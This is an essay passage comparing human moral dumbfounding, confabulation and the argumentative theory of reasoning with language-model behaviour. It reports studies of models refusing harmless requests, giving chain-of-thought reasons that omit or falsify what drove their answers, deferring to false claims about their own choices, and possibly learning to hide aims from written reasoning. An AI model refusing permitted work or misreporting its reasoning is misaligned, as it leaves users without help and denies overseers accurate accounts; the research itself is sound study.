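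The effect therefore seems real but much less common than the original interviews suggest. Royzman and colleagues derive a 68 percent estimate from those interviews by counting everyone who still condemned Julie and Mark at the end, including anyone who had a good reason to.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, a reply to Royzman and colleagues, that agreeing with a reason when an experimenter presents it is poor evidence that one's judgment depends on it. They ruled out dumbfounding only when participants had both mentioned a reason themselves and agreed with it, and later also checked whether participants applied the reason consistently to other cases. Few people passed all three tests for reasons about harm, and the researchers again found dumbfounding. They also note that four of Royzman's 53 students met the criteria for dumbfounding until an interviewer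 drew attention to their inconsistencies, which is itself a form of social pressure.

Their standard may be too strict, since people often apply their real reasons inconsistently. Someone who refuses to eat pigs because pigs suffer may still eat octopus. But checking whether a person applies the same reason elsewhere is the right kind of test, and it is much easier to run on a model, which can judge each of a hundred related cases with no memory of the others.

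### What a model that never runs out of words could show

Part of the evidence for dumbfounding in people is that they fall silent, look confused or say they can't explain. A language model can always produce a next token, so it can't be dumbfounded if that requires being lost for words. But the interviews recorded several responses that don't have to occur together.

A verdict can persist after the interviewer has excluded every reason for it. A model could certainly show this, and it is the part that matters most for the claim that reasons have no effect. The speaker can also bring back harms that the story rules out, as participants did when they mentioned inbreeding and then remembered the contraception. A model could do this too, and its chain of thought makes the lapse easy to find. If it writes that the siblings used two forms of contraception and, three sentences later, that they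 risked a pregnancy, the stipulation has had no effect on that part of its reasoning. (It might also be an ordinary failure to keep track of the facts, so the same model should face equally long stories with no moral content.)

A model can easily say that it has no reason for its verdict, but the admission would mean little. Royzman's students made it partly because the interviewer seemed to expect it, and a model trained to please users may concede almost any point that a user presses. If the model instead kept offering new reasons after its earlier ones were refuted, that would be just as hard to interpret, because it may simply be continuing the conversation in the usual way.

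*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how readily models produce moral reasons. The researchers collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley problem and a broken promise. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after an instruction to reason step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, the middle ones to social expectations and rules, and the highest two to abstract principles such as universal rights.

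The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. Stage 4, which appeals to law and social order and is typical of about half of adults, accounted for 10 percent. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17, and the average for each of the six dilemmas fell between 5.28 and 5.61. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned from training how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that normally produces it.

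They concede that the result may be partly circular, because the highest stages closely resemble what developers reward. They also overstate how strongly the uniform scores suggest that the models aren't responding to the particular dilemma. A philosopher who always appeals to rights would score the same on every dilemma while saying quite different things about each.

In some models, the choices did not match the justifications. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which argued at Stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gaps were smallest in DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Across all models, justification and choice were still fairly strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

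This "moral decoupling" would be a sign that the reasons don't produce the verdict, but measuring it requires assigning a stage to the choice itself, which takes an extra assumption. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. People at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do, and people who agree that he shouldn't steal can have different reasons, such as respect for the law or respect for the druggist's rights. A better test would be whether the stated principle, applied to the facts of the case, recommends the action the model chose.

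Decoupling is also nearly the reverse of dumbfounding. Haidt's participants had a verdict and no reasons, whereas these models gave impressive reasons that did not fit their verdict. The study does show that elevated moral language is no evidence that a verdict has any basis.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request may be the closest that models come to condemning a harmless taboo violation. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen program and the model refuses because the request sounds violent. Like the story of Julie and Mark, the request superficially resembles something forbidden but lacks the harm.

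The theory of *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests how people and AI models could both come to hold verdicts they can't explain. People learn that incest is wrong by hearing others call it wrong and change the subject, so they get a lot of practice applying the label and almost none explaining it. A model trained on thousands of forbidden requests paired with short refusals gets similarly lopsided practice. If this explanation is right, models also trained on explanations of why a request is harmful should refuse fewer harmless requests, which developers could test.

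Some needless refusals don't fit this pattern. When turning reasoning off changed the verdict, three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested tended to switch from refusing to complying, even with harmless requests. At least some of those refusals therefore depended on the reasoning, whereas distracting people in Haidt's unreported study did not change their verdicts.

A model's refusal can also be sensible even if the request is harmless. A reader who doubts the assurances about Julie and Mark is refusing to play along with a fiction, but a model that doubts a user is being careful, because the user may really be lying. The drunk-driver argument also applies, since if one in 20 people who send a certain message means harm, helping all of them is risky. A test for dumbfounding in models therefore needs stronger controls for disbelief than a test for people.

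### A dumbfounding test for models

Madur and the NeurIPS workshop study both gave models taboo scenarios, but they compared verdicts with and without reasoning. A dumbfounding test would remove the reasons for a verdict one at a time. The daughter's request for help with her late father's email account is a good case because the model's reasons for refusing are few and an experimenter can answer each one.

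| Reason for refusing | Fact that removes it |
|---|---|
| Her father can't agree to it | He left a signed letter asking her to use the account |
| His correspondents expected privacy | The account has only ever received mail from his insurer |
| Nobody can confirm who she is | The developer has checked her identity documents |
| The provider has a procedure for relatives | The provider has approved her access and told her to use the security questions |

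The experimenter would start with a model that nearly always refuses the original request, add the facts, and count how many refusals remain. The developer's instructions should also explicitly allow helping in this situation. Otherwise the model could fairly cite a rule, as Royzman's students did when they said incest is against the rules.

To control for disbelief, the experimenter should have the daughter state the facts in some runs and the developer state them in others. If doubt explains the refusals, they should become rarer when the developer, the more reliable source, vouches for her. In separate runs, the experimenter should ask the model how likely each fact is to be true, as Royzman and colleagues asked their students, and exclude the cases it rates unlikely. The model should also judge the same request in a story about another assistant, where the facts are stipulated to be true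 and nobody can be deceived. A model that refuses the daughter but says the assistant in the story should help is probably being cautious about this user. If it also condemns the assistant for helping, such caution no longer explains the refusal well.

The experiment also needs a control for pressure, in which the daughter pushes just as often and at the same length but adds no relevant facts, perhaps repeating that she is upset and has been waiting all day. If the model gives in as often as it does when she answers its objections, it is yielding to persistence. Some runs should present all the facts at the start, because a model that can read its own earlier refusals may repeat them to stay consistent.

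The test also needs an equivalent of the Heinz case, in which a refusal ought to disappear when the reasons for it do. For example, the daughter might ask the model to cancel her father's phone contract, and the model might decline because it doesn't know whether she has the authority. Suppose proof of her authority cuts refusals from 90 in 100 to 5, while removing all four objections to the email request cuts them only from 90 to 60. This would show that the model can give up a verdict when its reasons are gone, but often doesn't when the request resembles a break-in.

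The remaining 60 refusals would be the ones to read closely. In some chains of thought, the model might cite the privacy of correspondents who, by stipulation, don't exist. In others, it might offer a new principle, such as that nobody should answer security questions for someone else. Following McHugh and colleagues, the experimenter could then ask the same model to help a man answer his bank's security questions for his blind wife, at her request. If the model helps him without hesitation, that principle probably didn't make it refuse the daughter.

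## Confabulation: giving false reasons for one's own choice

A model that refuses the daughter by citing a principle it ignores in the next case has probably given a false reason for its refusal. People do this too, often without knowing it. Psychologists have run experiments in which they control what causes a person's choice, ask the person for reasons, and compare those reasons with the actual cause. These experiments are the main evidence for the misreport claim, that the reasons given are not what produced the verdict.

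Writers on AI often cite confabulation studies as precedents for unfaithful chains of thought. But psychologists in these studies ask for reasons after the choice, when giving a reason can no longer affect it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it.

Another difference is that the psychologists' question, "Why did you choose this one?", is about the cause of a past event, while a chain of thought is mostly about the problem in the prompt. The reasoning in the earlier Mbappé example consists of two statements about football and none about the model. These statements may leave out what caused the model's answer, and so mislead a reader who takes them for a full account, but they are not false statements about a cause.

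Some experimenters have also asked a model for its reasons after it answered, so the nearest parallels to the human experiments fall into two groups.

| Human experiment | Nearest experiment on models | When the model gives its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers choose among identical stockings | A hint in the prompt changes the answer | Before the answer |
| One half of a divided brain explains what the other half did | A model explains how it added two numbers | After the answer |
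| Experimenters swap the face or opinion that a person chose | Experimenters tell a model that it chose the other option | After the answer |
| Hypnosis makes an ordinary word disgusting | Steering pushes a model toward an answer | Before the answer |

### Influences that go unmentioned

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

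Some of those denials may have been true. A quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no effect, so more than half of those who picked it may have been right that position made no difference to them. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks add that position was probably not the immediate cause. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, a shopper who said the last pair felt softer was accurately reporting her impression, even though the impression was an illusion.

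Besides the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson ran several experiments in which they compared participants with outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The outsiders' guesses about what would influence a person closely matched the participants' reports of what had influenced them, even when those reports were wrong. We would expect this if both groups were applying the same everyday theories about behavior.

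The closest experiment on reasoning models tests whether they admit to using a hint in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. For individual kinds of hint, the rate was often below 20 percent. In a similar test by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. That training seems to make models more likely to mention hints, but the rate also depends heavily on which hints are used, as the gap between 39 and 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1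 shows.

These rates are higher than the shoppers' rate of zero, though a sentence that gives away the answer is far easier to notice than the order of four pairs of stockings. More importantly, a chain of thought that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but every sentence in it may be true. For this reason, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that hint tests overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are.

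Some chains of thought do contain a false step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. Its activations showed that it had worked backward from the hint to get 0.8, though it presented the number as the result of a calculation. This is a clear misreport in reasoning written before the answer, but it is a single case from a model with no special training in long chains of thought. It is also as much motivated reasoning as confabulation.

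Something irrelevant might sway a model's moral verdict without appearing in the reasons it gives. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about everyday experiences, such as a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral dilemmas. After unpleasant stories, models became less likely to choose the action that follows common moral rules. The largest average drop was more than 30 percentage points, in Llama-3.2-3B, on dilemmas with an obvious right answer.

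Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the same model's score, so much of that drop was not due to unpleasantness. No model scored much more than 10 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. The only large model in the study, GPT-4.1, showed no reliable effect when it judged other people's behavior.

The study also can't show much about misreporting, because in most of the tests the models gave only a verdict. When the researchers let Qwen3-4B reason first, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In the one chain of thought they quote, the model openly mentions the story it had read, about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness. It wrote that the story might have put the user in a bad mood and affected the decision. The model seems to have mistakenly predicted what an annoyed person would do, when the question was what to do.

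### Explaining what another process did

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters can then show something to only one half of the patient's brain. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) retells an example in which the right half sees the word "walk" and the patient gets up. The left half, which controls speech, never saw the instruction, but the patient says without hesitation that he got up because he wanted a drink. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain. He thinks everyone has one, and that the surgery only makes its work visible.

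These cases are persuasive because the experimenter knows the cause and knows that the speaking half couldn't have learned it. But they come from a small number of patients, most with long histories of epilepsy. To apply the result to everyone else, one has to assume that speech often lacks access to the causes of action in an undivided brain too. The cases show what people say without that access, but not how often other people lack it.

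The closest parallel in a model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After it added 36 and 59, its explanation falsely described carrying digits. A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Nothing in ordinary training makes the explanation match the method, and the training text contained many schoolbook explanations of carrying but none of how a neural network adds.

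A model's explanation sometimes matches the method it used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another experiment by Lindsey's group, in which the same model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have described its method correctly. But Šekrst points out that the explanation could be correct even if no part of the model had read its activations, because the same training text shaped both the method and the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson make the same point about people whose accounts of themselves happen to be true.

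Chat software often drops earlier chains of thought from the conversation, so a model asked why it refused a request may have to answer without the reasoning that preceded the refusal. It still has the request and its own answer, as an outsider would. In principle, it also has whatever tipped it toward refusal at the end of the prompt, because that is present again in its activations when the user asks why. By the time a psychologist asks about a choice, a person's brain is no longer in the state that produced it. The model may not use this extra information when it explains the refusal.

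### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some gave reasons that could not have explained their original choice. One participant said "I like earrings", although the woman he had preferred wore none.

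Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the choice blindness experiments to moral attitudes in 2012. People filled in a survey on a clipboard that secretly reversed the wording of two statements they had rated, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to agree with its opposite. Participants then read their answers aloud and explained them, and they detected between a third and a half of the reversals. Many of those who didn't notice argued for the position they had just rejected.

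Some participants may have noticed more than they admitted, because it is awkward to tell an experimenter that the form is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites measurements of pupil size that suggest people register some swaps without reporting them. The experiments also don't prove that people confabulate on trials without a swap. Reasons given for swapped choices sound much like reasons given for real ones, so the same process may produce both, but this evidence is indirect because remembered and invented reasons can sound alike.

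Accepting a swap can change later preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen, and others in which reversed political attitudes shifted voting intentions. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, the shift in political attitudes was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had argued for the reversed answer than among those who had only confirmed it. A reason that played no part in the first choice can therefore affect the next one. (Researchers have also used this kind of swap to make people evaluate their own arguments as if they were someone else's, which bears on Mercier and Sperber's theory.)

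Wu first repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot responses. They detected only 9 percent of 200 swaps. One participant had preferred a response that used Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The participants probably had weak preferences to begin with. Their choices agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

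Wu then asked 15 models to choose the better of two responses and give a reason. In the next message, Wu calmly referred to the other response as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent.

By this measure most of the models did far better than people, but they could reread their first answer. In a second version, that first answer was only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of the mistake rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected the mistake almost every time. Wu infers that some models recognize a choice as theirs by comparing the new message with their earlier text, not by monitoring themselves.

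That may be right, but "blindness" is a misleading name for what DeepSeek-R1 did, because the letter it had given was still in the conversation when it agreed that it had chosen the other one. Deference would explain this at least as well as a failure to keep track of its choice. In another condition, Wu stated the choice correctly but told the model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4 percent.

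Wu also removed DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought throughout the experiment, so the reasons that made the difference were the ones the model stated with its answer. We don't know how it would have responded if it could see its chain of thought. Wu reports that models gave way more often when their preference was weak, which would fit Haidt's theory. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label for that pair, and a model can hold such a preference firmly.

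An experiment closer to the card trick would edit the conversation. Suppose a model has refused to help the daughter get into her father's account. The experimenter replaces the refusal with an agreement to help, written in the model's style, and asks the model why it agreed. Nothing in the transcript would contradict the change. If the model then fluently defended helping, it would be doing what Johansson's participants did. If it objected that it would not have agreed, it would have to be relying on something other than the transcript, perhaps a new judgment of the request.

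### Implanting the verdict

Haidt argued for the role of feeling in moral judgment with a hypnosis experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley (2005). They told highly hypnotizable students, under hypnosis, to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of the students and "often" for the rest. The students then read short stories of wrongdoing and, on average, judged a story more harshly when it contained their word.

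A second experiment added a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Some students condemned him when his story contained their word. One invented a reason, suspecting that he was "up to something". Another could say only that it was wrong, which is close to moral dumbfounding.

The average rating of how wrong Dan's behavior was rose only from about 3 to about 14 on a 100-point scale, so most students still saw little or nothing wrong with it. The students were also a select group, and later research has found almost no effect of irrelevant disgust on moral judgment. The experiment therefore supports the misreport claim better than it supports Haidt's claims about emotion, since even a few students justifying a feeling that came from hypnosis are enough to show that people can do this.

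Steering is the obvious equivalent in a model, because the experimenter also introduces an influence whose source the subject doesn't know. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two small reasoning models toward or away from using a software tool, then had two language models sort the changes in the chain of thought into six types. One type was confabulated support, meaning facts, settings or user intentions that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Their results at full steering strength, added together and limited to changed decisions that both judges put in the same category, show mainly confabulated support in 108 of the 161 chains steered toward using a tool and 4 of the 88 steered away from it.

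This difference suggests that models invent facts when the implanted decision needs them. To use a tool, a model has to fill in settings such as a volume or a date, and if the user never gave them, it must make them up. To avoid a tool, it needs only doubts. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had originally run the search. Steered the other way, it wrote nearly three times as much, worried about whether it needed the state as well as the city, and ended by asking the user for more details. It invented nothing. It just gave a trivial concern too much weight. (The judges knew which response was the steered one and in which direction, so they may have been quick to see rationalization.)

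Cox and colleagues steered five chat models toward wrong answers on yes-or-no questions, including whether an action is socially acceptable. One model originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate. When steered, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, called it commendable, and approved. Its reasoning closely resembles that of the student who decided that Dan was up to something. In other cases, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment, the reasons stayed true but the answer changed anyway. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

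When a model's stated reasons support one answer and it gives the other, those reasons did not lead it to its answer. This non-entailment is therefore more informative than a false premise about whether the model misreports its reasons, but any careful reader can spot it. A false premise that fits the answer is harder to catch, and it may have helped to produce the answer.

The overall results are less clear than the examples suggest. In a sample of 200 steered responses, the judging model labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. This last label often meant that steering had damaged the reasoning. Any argument for a wrong answer must also contain a false premise, a bad inference or both, so the researchers were bound to find these patterns. To show that steering produces rationalization, they would need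 to compare these responses with wrong answers that the same models gave without steering.

Both studies also differ in timing from the hypnosis experiment, in which students judged Dan and then explained themselves. The steered models wrote their reasons first, and the researchers kept adding the vector at every token, including those of the final answer. The vector may have produced the reasons, which then produced the answer, or it may have produced each separately. One could test this by stopping the steering just before the final answer, or by giving the steered chain of thought to an unsteered copy of the model. If the unsteered copy also approved of telling on people, the invented reason would have been enough to produce the verdict. The reason would still be bad, and the chain of thought would still omit the vector, but the model would have acted on the reason it gave.

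We also learn little from implanted verdicts about how often models rationalize their own verdicts. Cox and colleagues tried steering only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and it hardly changed the model's answers. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they have already written, but the steering method may not suit this particular model.

### What models can report about their own states

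If models had no access to their own states, they could only guess when explaining their choices afterward. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest test for introspection. A report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report. A report that only imitates how people talk about themselves fails the test, even if it happens to be accurate.

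Their example of a failure is a poem about elephants by Google's Gemini. When asked about its creative process, the model described brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no way to read anything aloud. Their example of a success concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. If a model correctly infers a low temperature from how predictable its own text is, they count this as introspection because the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the report. This is a very minimal kind of introspection, because anyone else could make the same inference from the same text.

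Better evidence would be something that the model can report and an observer can't. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior could. Lindsey (2025) added the vector for a concept, such as bread, to models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. They sometimes said yes and named the concept.

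In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B with its reasoning turned off and Llama 3.1 405B. The results depended heavily on the layer where they added the vector. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54 percent of its coherent responses, but correct identifications did not exceed 14 percent at any layer. Without an injection, Qwen reported no injected thoughts in 30 trials, and Llama reported none in 50.

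Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept had been. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice a reaction in themselves and then make up its cause. Even the correct guesses may not come from introspection, since a model steered toward bread tends to talk about bread. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its reply, it named the right concept much less often.

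The evidence that Qwen detects injected thoughts is not entirely reliable. At many layers, the injection made Qwen just as likely to report that a different model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of coherent trials, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so a general tendency to say yes probably doesn't explain all of its reports.

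Lindsey also ran an experiment resembling choice-blindness studies. He put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model more often said the word was intended, and sometimes confabulated a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on an internal state as well as on the transcript.

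This is not yet the kind of access that an honest explanation of a verdict requires. To explain the refusal to the daughter, a model would have to identify which consideration decided its verdict and how much weight it had. Detecting a large artificial disturbance is much easier. The experimenters also didn't ask about moral verdicts or let the Qwen model reason before it replied.

Reading the activations with a second network doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic has trained pairs of networks, one to describe an activation in English and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

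### Whether people do any better

Some philosophers would say that this sets too high a standard. Šekrst draws on Gazzaniga and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes the self as a character in a story that the brain produces, with no inner observer to check the story against the facts. On this view, everyone's account of their own reasoning is partly invented, so a model that leaves out what influenced its choice, or makes up a tidier version, would be doing the same thing people do.

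Barez and colleagues reply that there are still good reasons to ask more of models than of people. A doctor's explanation can be checked against records and other evidence, while people often take a chain of thought at face value. Researchers can inspect a model's activations, but they have no right to inspect a doctor's thoughts. Training can also teach a model to keep its real aims out of its written reasoning, which, they say, doesn't normally happen to people. This last contrast seems too sharp, because children learn early which reasons adults will accept, and Haidt's theory depends on how well they learn it.

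These arguments concern how much accuracy to demand. They don't show whether people are in fact as unreliable as models, and the experiments can't either, because the researchers picked situations in which a true report was unlikely. They used causes that nobody would suspect, such as the order of identical stockings, or that surgery or sleight of hand had hidden from the person. Hint tests are also selective, since they count only cases where something that shouldn't matter changed the answer. A person who says she took an umbrella because of the rain is almost certainly right. So the 13 percent of swapped faces that people detected and the 25 percent of hints that models acknowledged are not estimates of how often people and models explain themselves truthfully.

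A fairer test would compare the model with an outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their participants. In the daughter's case, an experimenter could vary details across many requests, such as her tone, how recently her father died and whether she mentions money, and measure how much each one changes the rate of refusal. The model would then rate how much each detail had influenced it, once with its chain of thought still in the conversation and once without. A different model, shown only the request and the refusal, would rate the same details. If the first model's ratings were no more accurate than the outsider's even with its chain of thought available, its explanations would be educated guesses, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants. If they were more accurate only with the chain of thought, the written reasoning would contain real information about the causes of the verdict.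 If they were more accurate without it too, the model would have information about itself that was not in the text.

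## The argumentative theory and the audience of a chain of thought

People in the confabulation experiments were often wrong about why they had chosen something, yet they seldom hesitated to give a reason. Mercier and Sperber do not find this very strange, because they think people give reasons mainly for the benefit of others. Their argumentative theory is the source of the purpose claim, that reasoning serves to justify verdicts to others and not to find them. Unlike Haidt's theory, it raises the question of who, if anyone, a reasoning model's chain of thought is for.

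### From distrust to argument

The argumentative theory distinguishes reasoning from other kinds of inference. People constantly draw conclusions without knowing how, as when they see from a friend's face that she is annoyed. Mercier and Sperber reserve the word "reasoning" for cases where someone has in mind both a conclusion and an argument for it. Even then, the person recognizes by intuition that the premise supports the conclusion. If they needed a further reason to accept this, they would need another reason to accept that one, and so on forever. Mercier and Sperber therefore regard reasoning as one of many kinds of intuition, the kind that is about reasons. This view suits a language model rather well, since it has no separate system for reasoning either.

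Listeners learn a great deal from other people but risk being deceived, and if they lost more than they gained, they would stop listening. They protect themselves by judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and by comparing what she says with what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance. But it also blocks true and useful information from speakers they don't trust enough.

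Arguments can get such information through. In his 2016 review *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans, because she can see why his advice makes sense. Martin gets his message across and Sarah avoids a wasted trip. According to the theory, reasoning evolved mainly because exchanges like this benefit both sides.

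If so, people should reason differently when they produce arguments and when they judge them. A speaker who wants to persuade doesn't need arguments against her own position, so she should mostly find arguments for it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias or myside bias. She should also be lazy, because it takes less effort to open with a mediocre argument and answer whatever objection comes back than to prepare for every possible objection. Listeners should be stricter but fair, since they lose by accepting bad arguments and by rejecting good ones. Reasoning should therefore work best among people who disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right.

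The argumentative theory predicts that people reason worse alone. If they already have an opinion, they will find more reasons to support it, and if they don't, they will tend to choose whatever is easiest to justify. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, 68 percent of participants chose a large chocolate in the shape of a cockroach over a small heart-shaped one, although most people expected to enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust at a chocolate's shape.

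*The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, Stone's review of their 2017 book, describes a second social function that Mercier and Sperber give to reasons. People use reasons to explain their own conduct, so that others will trust them and know what to expect. This function is closer to Haidt's picture of someone protecting her reputation.

### More hope for argument than Haidt has

Mercier and Sperber describe Haidt's account of moral reasoning as very similar to theirs, and the two accounts are very similar on how people reason alone. They cite an experiment in which participants could give themselves a short, fun task and leave a long, hard one to a stranger. Those who did so rated their own behavior as fairer than the people who got the hard task rated it. This difference disappeared when participants had to judge while doing another mental task, so participants had apparently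 used reasoning to excuse themselves. That reflects poorly on reasoning, but it also counts against the claim that reasoning seldom changes a verdict, because here it made people judge themselves more leniently.

The two theories differ over what happens when someone argues back. Haidt thinks that an argument works by triggering a new intuition about the case, and that arguing may push two people with strong, opposite feelings further apart. In the argumentative theory, the listener also has an intuition about whether the reason supports the conclusion. That intuition can go against her feelings about the case, so a good enough argument can change her mind even after she has made it up. Mercier and Sperber credit intense public argument with the abolition of slavery, though it is hard to say how much of that change the arguments caused.

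The theories also differ over how much it should matter who is speaking. Haidt holds that a friend's condemnation of someone is persuasive in itself. Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that people may try harder to understand a speaker they respect, but expect them to judge the argument the same way whoever makes it. They report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments.

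### Four cards and a swapped argument

The best-known evidence that groups reason better than individuals comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people pick E and 4. According to Mercier and Sperber, about 10 percent of people solve the puzzle alone, but groups have reached a success rate of about 80 percent.

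Many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone, rather than just adopting the answer of their cleverest member. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, only 41 percent of five-person groups would contain such a person. Transcripts also show that most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong.

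Individuals can look for counterevidence when they want the rule to be false, so lack of ability doesn't explain their failures either. In one version, the rule was a stereotype. When it was unflattering to the participants' own group, more than half of them picked the cards that could refute it, compared with under 20 percent of everyone else.

Moral disagreements seldom have a provable answer, so Wason's puzzle may exaggerate how much argument helps resolve them. Mercier also collects studies of less clear-cut tasks, including medical diagnosis, judicial decisions and detecting lies. Discussion still helped, but by about 30 percent at most, far less than in the puzzle.

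The difference between producing and judging arguments is harder to test, because people usually judge different arguments from the ones they produce. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, got around this with the choice-blindness method. In their first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and wrote an argument for each answer they chose. They then saw the problems again with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their own answers. On one problem, the attributed answer and argument were really their own, and the experimenters had given them a false reminder of their earlier answer.

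About half of the participants said they had noticed the trick. Of those who had not noticed it, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They were also fairly discriminating, rejecting 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of their arguments for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage where participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer. When they then had to write an argument for it, they changed only 17 percent of wrong answers and 13 percent of right ones, so producing an argument did little to expose mistakes. When they later mistook their own arguments for someone else's, they rejected 69 percent of those for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones.

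Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a news article on the study, points out that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention. Those who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the trick, which gives this some support. The false reminder is a bigger problem because it left participants choosing between one right and one wrong answer. Those who had answered wrongly saw their own answer next to the right one, which they believed they had given. Guessing would have made half of the participants correct. In the first experiment, 62 percent were correct at this stage, up from 41 percent when they had five answers to choose from. That is better than guessing, but some of the improvement probably came from having fewer options rather than stricter judgment.

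### Thinking alone, and other objections

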